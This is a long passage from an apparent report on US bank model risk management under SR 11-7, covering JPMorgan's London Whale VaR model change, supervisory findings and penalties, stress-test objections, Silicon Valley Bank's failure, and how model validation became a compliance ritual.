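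*JP Morgan’s ‘London whale’ losses spark VAR debate* describes a split among experts over how far VaR was to blame, with some seeing it as an "innocent bystander" and others as a "willing accomplice". The bank denied that it had changed the model to give traders more room. In Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan’s Trading Debacle*, Dimon described the change as one of the "constant changes and updates" that banks make to their models. MSCI, which sells risk models, agreed that models should evolve, but thought the new one had given no warning and might have created bad incentives, since the CIO somehow increased risks that the model didn't capture.

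The Subcommittee concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled without the new model. An OCC model expert said that the traders would have had to reduce risk if the bank had not rushed the approval. Bruno Iksil, the trader who ran the portfolio, wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR and risk-weighted assets had kept him from selling as much protection as he wanted. Dimon told Congress that the model let the traders take more risk and "contributed to what happened".

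There is also good evidence that the old model might not have stopped them. Iksil wrote that the portfolio had begun losing money "in an uncontrollable way" by 24 January, before the new model took effect. Managers had already responded to one breach by raising the limit and could have done so again. They also tolerated other breaches. By 19 April the portfolio had exceeded one limit on its sensitivity to credit markets for 71 days and was 1,074% above it.

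Another measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year, rose from $2.0 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion on 22 February. The CIO's chief market risk officer wrote that the new numbers looked "like garbage". The $6.3 billion estimate was very close to the actual loss, though this was partly luck, because the measure was not a forecast for 2012. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study of the bank's limits and models, also describes how the CIO disregarded several measures besides VaR. Valerian attributes the loss to a series of bad collective decisions.

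The new model probably contributed to the loss, but the traders chose the positions and their managers let them keep adding more. The old model would have shown the bank over its total VaR limit in each month from February to May, and Dimon would have had to keep approving increases to the limit or ask why the CIO needed them. The new model didn't show those breaches, so nobody had to put that choice to him.

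The model also helped hide the CIO's risk from investors, whether or not anyone intended it to. JPMorgan's April filing reported a first-quarter VaR for the CIO only $3 million higher than the previous quarter's and did not mention that the model had changed. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure*, the bank later told the securities regulator that the new model was an "interim change", already reversed by the time of its May report, and that it had no duty to disclose the change earlier.

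### Incentives, competence and influence

The incentives around this model were bad by the standard of SR 11-7's conditions for effective challenge. Its builder reported to the traders, and its results determined how much they could trade. Rik Green Investor Forum asked what would have happened if the employee who used the model, and who reported to its creator, had found a mistake. The CIO's own risk managers could have been a second check, but CFO reported from the task force's findings that some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge the office.

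The competence of the bank's oversight staff varied. The CIO's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built their positions. The Model Review Group missed the formula error and skipped an obvious comparison, but it recognized that the spreadsheets were dangerous. In March 2012, the bank's internal auditors noticed that the CIO was using risk and valuation models that the group had not reviewed.

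The worst failure was one of influence. The Model Review Group had identified a serious weakness before the approval but could not, or did not, make the CIO fix it first. The group could have prevented the harm without finding the formula error. If it had withheld approval until the calculation was automated, the CIO would have had to keep using the old model.

### What the bank had told the OCC's examiners

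The OCC had 65 examiners at JPMorgan. Banks needed the OCC's approval for VaR models that determined their regulatory capital, but not for models they used only for internal risk management.

In January the bank disclosed the four-day breach, the coming model change and the expected 44% drop in VaR in routine emails to the OCC. The Subcommittee found no evidence that any examiner asked about them. At a meeting on 1 March the bank said that its average VaR had fallen from $126 million in January to $109 million in February because of the CIO's new methodology. The OCC's notes record no questions about the drop. Examiners knew that the CIO's limit had stayed the same, and they accepted the bank's proposal to deal with it later.

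JPMorgan made supervision of the portfolio harder in other ways. Its monthly profit reports did not show the portfolio separately, and its valuation reports for February and March were late. The OCC did not ask for them until 13 April, and the bank sent them the same day. After the first press stories on 6 April, the bank told regulators that the portfolio had lost $580 million in the first quarter. Its internal figure was $719 million, and by 13 April total losses had reached $1.25 billion. On 19 April the OCC asked about the breached limits, received reassurances, and four days later considered the matter closed. The bank next updated the OCC on 4 May, reporting losses of about $1.6 billion.

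In an internal review that October, the OCC acknowledged that it had received reports showing the model change and the large fall in VaR. Its examiners had regarded the portfolio as a low-risk hedge and given it low priority. The review recommended using more derivatives specialists, examining capital models before problems arose and following up supervisory findings more strictly. It also criticized the bank's reports as poor and opaque. That criticism is fair for the trading losses but much less so for the model. By late January the OCC had received emails showing that the CIO had broken a limit and was about to adopt a model that would nearly halve its measured risk. Those emails gave examiners enough reason to question the model without seeing the spreadsheet.

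### Orders and penalties

The OCC responded with six confidential letters containing 20 supervisory findings. In one, dated November 2012, it said the bank's control of its VaR models was weak and amounted to an "unsafe and unsound banking practice". JPMorgan had been using several VaR models without proper internal review, and others without the regulatory approval they required.

Regulators issued public orders on 14 January 2013. In its consent order, the OCC (2013) found that the bank's model risk management did not adequately control certain models of market and price risk. According to Investment Executive, JPMorgan neither admitted nor denied the deficiencies but agreed to remedy them in model risk management, governance, valuation and internal audit. American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist* reported that the bank had to set up a compliance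 committee and, within 90 days, submit a plan for managing the risks of the trading covered by the order. A separate order from the Federal Reserve (2013) required the parent company to continue improving its risk management, finance and internal audit.

The Associated Press (2013) reported that neither order carried a fine. The Subcommittee also noticed that one of the bank's new promises merely restated its old policy. Under that policy, a business that broke a risk limit would promptly reduce its exposure unless it obtained a temporary exception, as the CIO had in January 2012.

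Regulators fined the bank a total of $1.02 billion in September and October 2013, according to Dolfing (2024). This was about a sixth of what the bank had already lost on the trades. The OCC imposed $300 million of the fines and listed inadequate development and implementation of models among the bank's deficiencies, along with poor oversight and poor control over the pricing of trades. The regulators did not set a separate amount for the failed validation.

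## 2013 to 2023: How examiners enforced the guidance and what they missed

JPMorgan's consent order came after the bank had lost more than $6 billion. Examiners did most of their work on SR 11-7 in private, with no such loss to prompt them. They read banks' validation reports and told managers what to fix. The guidance was not legally binding, but banks had strong reasons to follow it.

### How a non-binding text came to bind

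Suppose examiners issue a supervisory finding because a bank prices its loans with a model that nobody has validated. *Parsing the Content of Bank Supervision* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hirtle and Lucca, 2016) describes how the Federal Reserve follows up on supervisory findings. The finding names the problem and a deadline for fixing it. The bank draws up a plan, and examiners later check whether it carried the plan out. If it didn't, they can reissue the finding as one that needs "immediate attention", and then turn to a private agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding, or to a public order. A bank that breaks a public order risks fines, limits on its growth or having to sell assets.

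Unresolved findings can also lower the bank's supervisory rating. The rating is confidential, but it affects what the bank pays for emergency loans from the Federal Reserve and whether it can merge with another bank or open branches. A bank planning a merger therefore has reason to fix a weak validation process long before regulators draft an order.

Some models were also subject to binding rules. The OCC reminded its examiners in *Model Risk Management* (2021) that the capital rules require certain banks to review, approve and validate the models they use to calculate regulatory capital. For most other models, the pressure to follow the guidance came from examinations.

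### An examination from start to finish

The OCC wrote *Model Risk Management* as a handbook for its examiners. It is more than 100 pages long and prints passages of SR 11-7 in boxes beside the OCC's own instructions. The OCC (2026) withdrew it together with SR 11-7.

An examiner starts by reading the work papers from earlier examinations, the internal and external audit reports with management's replies, and the bank's list of unresolved model problems. The bank also provides its model policies, the minutes of its board and committees, and the reports its managers use to oversee models. The examiner then asks managers what has changed since the last examination, such as staff, data, vendors or the models themselves. The OCC uses this information to set the scope of the examination and to decide, case by case, whether to involve its own economists.

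Examiners read only a sample of the bank's model documentation and validation reports. In the validation reports, they look for the three core elements of SR 11-7 and check what the bank did about significant problems. If the bank kept using a flawed model, they ask what limits it placed on the model's use.

Examiners also look for signs of effective challenge. They check whether validators have the authority and pay incentives that SR 11-7 called for, and whether the minutes show directors discussing serious problems. They talk to developers about whether the data suit the model's purpose. A yes-or-no questionnaire covers more basic matters, including whether management's reports count the models in use that have not been validated or are overdue for validation.

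The OCC's instructions on testing mostly direct examiners to review the bank's own tests. Examiners determine, for example, whether the validators' sensitivity analysis was thorough and whether the bank investigated large misses in its back-tests. None of these steps requires rerunning the model. If examiners still have serious concerns about problems that could materially harm the bank, they expand the examination with what the OCC calls verification procedures.

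This approach is good at finding work that a bank has left undone. An examiner who followed it at JPMorgan in early 2012 would probably have noticed that the validators had asked for fixes and that nobody had set dates for them, but could easily have missed the formula error, because the validators' report did not mention it.

Some models can't be back-tested. Banks use models to flag transactions that might involve money laundering, but nobody knows how much laundering took place, so reviewers have no true total to compare with the alerts. The OCC describes a common substitute, in which reviewers calculate what share of the alerts warranted a report to the authorities, then sample transactions that raised no alert and look for suspicious ones.

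The second check needs large samples. Suppose a million transactions raised no alert, and reviewers find nothing suspicious in a random sample of 300. If 1% of the million were suspicious, a sample that size would still come up clean about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that it missed fewer than 10,000 suspicious transactions, but it may still have missed thousands. Even this conclusion assumes that the reviewers recognize a suspicious transaction when they see one.

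At the end of the examination, the examiner rates the amount of risk as low, moderate or high and the bank's management of it as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. The examiner discusses the conclusions with the official in charge of the bank's supervision, then with the bank's managers, and asks the managers to commit to any necessary corrections. Weaknesses that require action become supervisory findings. The examiner also recommends what the next examination should cover and how many people it will need.

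### A public order that demanded validation

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) legally required M.Y. Safra Bank, a New York savings bank, to validate its models. Between November 2016 and February 2019, the bank had opened accounts for cryptocurrency businesses, including exchanges and cash machine operators, without adequately considering the risk of money laundering. These customers' wire transfers and other payments greatly increased the bank's transaction volume, and its monitoring did not keep up. The OCC began an examination in July 2019 and issued the order the following January. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

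The order gave the bank's board 90 days to adopt new controls, including periodic independent validation of the models and thresholds that the bank used to detect suspicious transactions. The bank had to test whether the thresholds suited its customers, have senior managers approve any threshold changes, and keep records for auditors and examiners. Internal audit also had to check the thresholds. A committee with a majority of outside directors would report to the board every quarter, and the board would forward the reports to the OCC.

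These demands closely resemble SR 11-7, but the OCC's legal basis for the order was the bank's violations of anti-money-laundering law and its failure to give notice that it was departing from its business plan. Supervisors have less discretion in anti-money-laundering enforcement than in most other areas. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that federal law requires supervisors to issue a formal order if a bank does not correct such violations. An equally poor model for pricing loans would not have triggered that requirement.

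### Objections to capital plans

The Federal Reserve had the most power over banks' models through its annual stress test of the largest banks, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review. Each bank submitted a plan for its dividends and share buybacks and estimated how its capital would hold up in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve made its own estimates and could object to the plan if the bank's capital fell below a minimum. It could also object on qualitative grounds if it did not trust how the bank had produced its estimates, even when the bank had plenty of capital.

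The Federal Reserve objected to five of 30 capital plans in its *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014). Only Zions failed because its projected capital was too low. The table shows each bank's lowest projected common equity, as a share of its risk-weighted assets, in the Federal Reserve's harshest scenario. The required minimum was 5%.

| Bank | Lowest projected ratio | Modeling weaknesses that the Federal Reserve cited |
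|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Projections of revenue and losses for major parts of its global business; scenarios that did not cover all its activities |
| HSBC North America | 6.6% | Estimates of revenue and losses for major operations |
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Estimates of revenue and losses; checks on whether loss estimates suited the scenario |
| Santander Holdings USA | 7.9% | Assumptions and analysis behind the plan |
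| Zions | 4.4% | None; it fell below the minimum |

RBS Citizens had a higher ratio than most of the banks that passed. The Federal Reserve also criticized governance and internal controls at HSBC, RBS Citizens and Santander, and it did not publish how much weight the modeling problems carried. It wrote that none of Citigroup's deficiencies would have justified an objection alone, but that together they made the whole planning process unreliable. Supervisors had raised some of these problems with Citigroup privately, and the objection made them public after the bank failed to improve enough.

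After an objection, the Federal Reserve could stop all payments to shareholders, but in practice it let the banks continue paying at their existing level and blocked the increases they had requested. The four banks that failed on qualitative grounds had to resubmit their plans by June 2014. At their request, the Federal Reserve extended the deadline to January 2015, but it allowed no increases until it had approved a new plan (*Deadline extension for capital plan resubmissions*, 2014). Poor modeling therefore directly limited what shareholders received, which a confidential finding seldom did.

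In 2015 the Federal Reserve objected to two more capital plans on qualitative grounds and approved one conditionally (Federal Reserve, 2015). In 2018 it objected to the capital plan of Deutsche Bank's US business, partly because of the assumptions and methods the firm used to forecast revenues and losses. In 2019 it stopped issuing qualitative objections for most firms.

The Federal Reserve's own stress-test models also had weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016) that the Federal Reserve managed the risk of its individual models but had not applied the same principles to the whole system of models that produces the final capital ratios. The Federal Reserve also had not measured how uncertain those ratios were. JPMorgan's lowest ratio in 2014 was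 5.5%, half a percentage point above the 5% minimum, and without an estimate of the error, nobody could tell whether that margin was comfortable.

### What the confidential findings show

*A Peek behind the Curtain of Bank Supervision* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hirtle and Lucca, 2016) observes that most supervision, including its findings, is confidential, which limits public debate about it. The cases that become public are therefore a biased sample. If an examiner spots a bad model and the bank quietly replaces it, outsiders don't hear about the success.

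*Parsing the Content of Bank Supervision* analyzes about 38,000 findings that the Federal Reserve issued from 2009 to 2014. The three economists who wrote it worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and had access to the findings themselves. They used a statistical method to sort the text into five topics according to which words tend to occur together. One topic was risk modeling, whose most common phrases included "stress testing" and "model validation". It is a rough measure of how examiners enforced SR 11-7, because the topic is broader than the guidance, the first two years of data predate it, and the data leave out the OCC's findings.

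Risk modeling accounted for only 9% of new findings overall, but for about half at the 32 companies that took part in the stress tests and less than a tenth at other bank holding companies. After allowing for size, stress-tested companies received about 5.5 more findings per quarter than other holding companies, and about 2.5 of these concerned risk modeling. The number of findings jumped from about one per quarter to about four at around $50 billion in assets, the threshold for the stress tests. Examiners probably looked harder at banks just above the threshold, since those banks are unlikely to have had models four times as bad as banks just below it. A small number of findings is therefore weak evidence that a bank's models are good.

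Banks took more than 500 days on average to resolve a finding about risk modeling, compared with less than 270 for one about compliance. They also took longer when they already had many open findings. Those banks may have lacked the staff to deal with them all, although the economists caution that banks with many findings may simply be in worse condition.

A bank's rating was more likely to be downgraded when the bank accumulated findings about its loans or capital. Findings about risk modeling were not associated with downgrades or public orders. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that either banks dealt with modeling problems promptly or supervisors considered them less urgent. The second explanation fits the 500 days better. But the comparison leaves out objections to capital plans, which were a serious consequence of poor modeling at the banks that received most of the modeling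 findings.

### Whether internal models stayed truthful

Examiners could get banks to write better validation reports without making the models more accurate. Three statistical studies are relevant because they examine models that determined how much capital a bank had to hold, but none measures the effect of SR 11-7 itself.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined the VaR exceptions, or losses greater than VaR, that large banks reported from 2002 to 2012, mostly before the guidance. If banks report VaR honestly, their capital should not predict how often they have exceptions. The paper found that after a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the next quarter. The pattern was stronger at banks with larger trading operations and in periods of stress across the financial system. Banks short of capital gain most from a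 low VaR, so underreporting would produce this pattern. Weak banks may also have been slower to update their models, but a test based on the Basel penalties for exceptions gave further support for underreporting.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) makes a more direct comparison, using large loans that several US banks share. Each bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default, and because the borrower is the same, differences between the estimates must come from the banks. In confidential supervisory data from the early 2010s, banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. Across a loan portfolio, the gap could reach one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on their loans, which suggests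 that these banks did not fully believe their own estimates.

Of the three studies, this one bears most closely on SR 11-7, because it covers US banks and much of its data comes from after April 2011. It indicates that SR 11-7 did not remove the bias, though it can't show whether the bias would have been worse without the guidance. It also suggests that supervisors can usefully supplement a bank's own validation by comparing estimates across banks to find which banks are consistently low, since a validator at one bank can't see the others' estimates.

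*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) studies German banks, which SR 11-7 did not cover. From 2007 these banks could use their own models to set the capital they held against loans. They moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the paper could compare loans under the new system with loans still under the old one. The models used for regulation underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often and cost the banks more, but required less capital.

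The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they were reporting loans as safe while pricing them as risky. Bad luck or the financial crisis might explain the low forecasts, but not this mismatch. Loan officers apparently knew something that the regulatory model left out. A validator who compared the model only with its own documentation would not have noticed. All three studies detected the problem by checking the model against something its owner had less reason or ability to distort, such as a trading loss, another bank's estimate or the price of a loan.

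### The 2018 and 2021 limits on guidance

Banks complained that examiners treated guidance as law. In September 2018 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and three other agencies responded with the *Interagency Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance*. They confirmed that guidance does not have the force of law and said they would not take enforcement action based on it. Examiners would no longer criticize a bank for a "violation" of guidance.

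Two trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, then petitioned the agencies to make the statement binding. In 2021 the agencies adopted it as rules and clarified that the limit also applied to supervisory findings. They refused a further request to confine findings to violations of law, so examiners could still criticize unsafe practices and cite guidance for examples of safe ones.

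The change mattered most for how examiners justified findings. An examiner could no longer say only that a bank had not validated a model as SR 11-7 requires, and had to explain how the missing validation could hurt the bank. That is not difficult for a model that prices billions of dollars in loans, but it is harder for a documentation gap in a minor model, where the examiner might previously have cited a paragraph of the guidance. The OCC published its handbook several months after the 2021 rules and still used SR 11-7 as its main description of good practice.

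### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank, along with more than two dozen confidential documents, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The law also required an independent review, the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The public could see how supervisors had handled a model weakness only because the bank had failed.

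The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money with it. Most of the deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully, and the bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the April review, the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it broke one again and responded by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank.

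A simplified example shows why this worked. Suppose a bank has $100 of securities that lose 5% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. It funds them partly with $90 of deposits. If depositors keep their money in the bank at a low fixed rate, the deposits become more valuable to the bank as market rates rise, and this offsets part of the loss. The size of the offset depends on how long the bank assumes they will stay:

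Short stay: $5.00 − (2% × $90) = $3.20 net loss

Long stay: $5.00 − (4% × $90) = $1.40 net loss

The bank's securities and deposits are the same under both assumptions, but the second cuts the measured risk by more than half. Nobody can know the correct figure in advance because it depends on what depositors will do. The Federal Reserve called the bank's new assumptions "counterintuitive". Depositors usually have more reason to move their money when rates are rising, and most of this bank's depositors would lose money if it failed.

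Over the same period the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates. Starting in July 2022, it repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, and later that year it switched to less conservative assumptions in the test. Like JPMorgan's CIO ten years earlier, it changed how it measured the risk without reducing the risk.

Examiners noticed weaknesses in the bank's management of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but each time they raised them only in written advice or conversation and did not issue a finding. In October 2022 the bank told them that its interest income, which it had expected to rise with interest rates, would now fall. On 15 November the Federal Reserve issued a finding on interest rate simulation and modeling, and told the bank its simulations were "not reliable". Less than four months later, depositors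 withdrew more than $40 billion in one day and the bank failed.

At the average pace that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured, the bank would have resolved the November finding in about March 2024. A finding after the 2020 examination would probably have led to a fix during 2022, while the bank still had some time to reduce its exposure. A better model might not have saved the bank, because its managers had already seen the breached limits and chosen to change the assumptions.

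Supervisors delayed even though they had evidence of problems. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Until 2021, the Federal Reserve supervised it as a smaller regional bank, with a team of about eight, and rated it satisfactory or better. When a new team of 20 took over, those ratings made downgrades harder to justify, and the staff kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. The first downgrade since 2017 came in August 2022. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

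The Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk, and the board often treated supervisory findings as a compliance exercise. The Federal Reserve also blamed its own policy shift toward less assertive supervision. The 2018 and 2021 limits on guidance were part of that shift, but they don't explain why examiners didn't challenge the interest rate model. The bank was breaking its own risk limits, so examiners could have called the practice unsafe without citing SR 11-7.

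## 2017 to 2026: Where validation turned into paperwork

A bank can validate every model on schedule, file the reports and leave the models unchanged. It is then treating validation as a compliance exercise, much as Silicon Valley Bank's board treated supervisory findings. The FDIC adopted SR 11-7 in June 2017, and by 2021 bankers were telling regulators that some of the work done under it was pointless. The bankers stood to gain from less work, but many of their examples are specific enough to judge.

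### Signs of a ritual

A long run of validation reports that never lead to a change in a model is a warning sign, and so are findings that change only the paperwork. Suppose a bank's validators make 120 findings in a year, but they only ask for clearer documentation and never question an assumption or restrict a model's use. The bank then has better documentation of the same models.

Some banks measure the success of validation by deadlines met and the completeness of the model inventory. A head of validation can truthfully tell the board that staff finished 98% of validations on time, even if half of them missed a serious error. Deadlines do matter for repairs. A tracking system might have kept JPMorgan's new VaR model out of use until the CIO had fixed the problems validators found.

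Examining trivial and critical models in the same depth is also a bad sign. Suppose ten validators, each with 1,600 working hours a year, are responsible for 400 models. If they divide their time equally, each model gets 40 hours. If 20 of the models drive most of the bank's lending and capital, the validators could spend 400 hours on each of those and still have about 21 hours for each of the rest. Equal treatment here gives the most important models a tenth of the time they could have had, although it looks thorough in an inventory.

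If a bank always sides with developers over its validators, the validators have no influence, and an outsider can discover this by comparing their objections with the bank's decisions. Validators who never disagree with developers may be avoiding a quarrel with a profitable business unit.

### Why effort moves to what people can count

An internal auditor can find every overdue validation by sorting the inventory by date. To judge whether a validator challenged a model hard enough, the auditor has to understand the model and redo part of the review, and the two may still disagree with no way to settle it. *Common elements in validation of risk models used in financial institutions*, a chapter by writers from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and Fordham University, notes that many of the techniques validators use are informal and can lead to disputes with a model's users, with no clear criteria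 for resolving them.

An auditor can easily show that a report is 40 days late. It is harder to show that the validator should have questioned more closely how long depositors will keep their money in the bank, because the validator can reply that the assumption was reasonable. Auditors and examiners therefore have a reason to raise late reports, and managers have a reason to prevent them. When validators run short of time, they are likely to cut the analysis to meet the deadline.

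Boards may add to the pressure. Risk.net's *The loneliness of the model risk manager* reports that model risk executives think challenge and regulatory expectations alone rarely hold a board's attention. They expect boards to listen more to teams that offer automation and faster validation. Automation can free time for analysis, but validators can also finish faster by asking fewer questions.

Examiners have also judged competence by things they can check easily. Stout's *BSA/AML and Sanctions Model Risk Management Practical Recommendations and Lessons Learned*, a guide from a consultancy that advises banks on validation, warns that regulators have judged banks' diligence partly by the validation team's biographies. A biography is weak evidence that someone can find a model's flaws. In an interview with RBC Borealis, a manager who hires validators for Royal Bank of Canada said that people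 wrongly assume anyone with a statistics degree can quickly master machine learning models. Validators need as much expertise as the developers they challenge, and the manager had found such people hard to hire.

The Federal Reserve and OCC invited some of this counting in 2011. Much of what they told internal auditors to check, such as the timeliness of validations and the completeness of the inventory, is easy to count, but they gave auditors no measure for validators' competence or incentives. Banks were to record the dates of completed and planned validations in the inventory, and to list any variation of a model that needed its own validation as a separate model. The agencies also recommended full validation at a fixed interval for "all models", although the rigor of validation was supposed to depend on how complex and important a bank's models are.

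Michael Power described the general pattern in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), 14 years before SR 11-7. Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability. Organizations respond to those demands by making their work easier to audit, which sometimes makes the work itself worse.

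Power's theory fits the incentives of bank validators well, but critics objected that Power's book tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. Power (2024) takes up this objection in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*. The evidence about banks has a similar bias, since bankers seldom write to regulators about validations that went smoothly. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, offers an explanation of why audit practices persist and grow, and concludes that they can also add value.

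Documentation is the best example of a practice that can either help validation or become mere paperwork. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted it partly because it "makes compliance with policy transparent", and a bank can satisfy that purpose with a thick file that nobody reads. But good documentation also lets someone unfamiliar with a model test it without relying on the developer's account. Such documentation of the old VaR model would have helped at JPMorgan, where even the new model's designer had never fully understood the old one. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024), by researchers who have worked on models at banks, recommends that universities adopt documentation and effective challenge too.

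One test for telling the two uses apart is to give the file to a competent outsider and ask them to predict the model's output on a few inputs and the conditions under which it is likely to fail. If they can't, the documentation is inadequate, however long it is.

### Anti-money-laundering software

US banks have to watch for money laundering and avoid dealing with people and countries under sanctions. Monitoring software raises an alert when transactions match a rule, such as several large cash deposits by one customer in a week. An investigator reads each alert and decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report with the government. Other software compares the names of customers and payees with sanctions lists.

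For years, compliance staff had asked which of these systems counted as models under SR 11-7. The agencies responded in April 2021 with the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), or SR 21-8. They repeated that SR 11-7 did not have the force of law and wrote that its contents were not "templates". A simple tool that flags transactions above a set value was probably not a model, but each bank could decide for itself. Banks could make minor changes without revalidating a system and did not have to duplicate tests. The agencies also requested comments on several questions, including whether model risk management was delaying improvements.

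The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large banks, replied that examiners had directed some of its members to apply SR 11-7 "to the letter". As a result, banks spent heavily documenting whether their sanctions software detected unrealistic spellings such as "N0Rth K0Re@". The institute argued that the overwhelming majority of hits involve reasonable variations of a name. But hits don't include disguised names that get past the software, so this evidence is weaker than it appears. Stout describes testing with deliberately altered names as a normal part of validation. The complaint about the amount of work is more persuasive, since a bank could test a random sample of odd spellings and report the failure rate.

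Members of the institute also found it hard to switch off monitoring rules that led to very few reports, because of concern that the bank might then miss something. Suppose a rule raises 10,000 alerts a year, each takes an investigator 20 minutes, and five of them lead to reports. Investigators then spend about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to produce five reports. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on what the reports contain. The government generally doesn't tell banks whether a report was useful, so validators can't use outcomes analysis to find out. They check coverage, procedures and documents instead, which is one reason this field produced so many complaints.

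The American Bankers Association (2021) collected complaints from banks of all sizes. At one bank, examiners treated about 60 monitoring rules as a single model but expected the bank to validate each rule. At another, they classified the software that compared names with a sanctions list as a model, but not the program that rated customers' risk. This classification is hard to reconcile with SR 11-7's definition of a model, because a risk rating is much closer to a quantitative estimate than a name match is.

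Some banks had to consider revalidating their screening software whenever they updated the sanctions list, which can happen daily. Several bankers told the association that when they weren't sure whether a change counted as material, they delayed or dropped it. Criminals adapt to a bank's rules, so delaying a change can let money laundering continue. In those cases the review made the system worse, even if every validation report was accurate.

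Examiners also often required banks to run a new system alongside the old one for six to twelve months or longer. The association suggested comparing the two systems on past transactions instead. JPMorgan's failed VaR approval shows why some comparison is needed, and banks can do one on past data within days. A live trial adds evidence about data feeds and new patterns of crime, but some parts of an urgent change can usually go ahead without waiting for it.

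Bankers described the combination of compliance testing, audit and model validation as "checkers checking checkers". According to the association, none of them found an example in which the additional layers had detected a problem or improved risk management. That would be a serious criticism if it were true of monitoring software in general, but many of these bankers ran the systems that validators were delaying, and they may not have looked hard for examples. The association's own letter also describes a review that changes a model, in which compliance staff look for suspicious transactions just below the alert threshold and model risk staff then adjust the threshold.

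Neither trade group described a case in which validators had stopped a bad model, though banks have little reason to publicize one. The Bank Policy Institute did accept that the guidance could improve models of credit, capital and liquidity. The American Bankers Association wrote that SR 11-7 had "worked well" for ten years, and it opposed changing the text. Its members who managed model risk liked the guidance, and most complaints came from their colleagues in compliance.

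Practice also varied widely between banks. One regional bank told the association that its validators approved new monitoring scenarios without causing delays. Some members of the Bank Policy Institute classified nearly all their anti-money-laundering tools as models, while others classified far fewer. Some allowed waivers, and others applied the same procedure to every model. Examiners' demands may explain some of these differences, but banks evidently had some freedom to avoid the worst delays.

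The trade groups' figures don't show the typical workload. The 60 rules come from one bank. The Bank Policy Institute later said that SR 11-7 had delayed approval of new or updated AI tools by up to nine months, PYMNTS reported, but the longest delay is a poor guide to the average. Consultancies have published surveys too, including one on the state of validation, with a checklist attached, from Deloitte's financial risk practice in the Netherlands. Consultancies that sell validation advice gain when banks believe they are behind their peers, and the trade groups gain when regulators believe that banks are doing too much.

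Banks create some of the demand for checklists. CBA, another trade group, urged the agencies to adopt criteria that, if met, would "by default" establish effective model risk management. The American Bankers Association wanted examples of material changes. Such lists help banks by making examinations predictable, but they also make it easier to pass one without any effective challenge.

Banks still faced pressure to validate their anti-money-laundering systems after the 2021 statement. Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* points out that the law requires these systems to be reasonably designed, and a regulator could easily decide that an unvalidated monitoring system falls short. A cautious compliance officer would therefore keep validating. The agencies withdrew the statement in April 2026, along with SR 11-7. Two months later, The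 Clearing House (2026) reported that banks were still asking for a more tailored approach to model risk in anti-money-laundering work.

### Small banks and the yearly validation

In October 2025 the OCC told community banks (which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets) that it did not require them to validate their models every year. It wrote that people had taken the "fixed interval" in SR 11-7 to mean one year. Some small banks with simple models had fully validated them every year. Others had set up their own modeling teams in case a vendor's model became unavailable.

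The mistake is easy to understand, because the only definite interval in the 2011 text was for yearly reviews, which could be much lighter than a full validation. Treating each review as a full validation was the safest choice for a bank that feared criticism. Stout, an outside adviser, also recommended validating anti-money-laundering and sanctions models every 12 to 18 months.

Some small banks may have validated their models more often than large ones. The American Bankers Association described a larger bank, which it considered typical, as validating its anti-money-laundering models every one to three years depending on their importance. A small bank that validated every model annually was checking its least important model as often as the larger bank checked its most important ones.

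The OCC did not say who had misread the guidance or how many banks were affected. Its promise to give its community bank examiners the same message suggests that some of them had contributed to the misreading. It also promised not to criticize a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated, as long as the bank had made a reasonable decision based on its risks. The agency was trying to reduce regulatory burden at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize wasted work, and it did not discuss errors that the yearly validations might have caught.

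A bad model can still hurt a small bank, particularly a vendor model that few of its staff understand. How often a bank should validate a model depends on how quickly the model or its environment changes and how much the bank could lose. A stable calculation may need little more than a yearly check, while a deposit model may need a new validation a few months after interest rates start to rise.

### Validation reports drafted by AI

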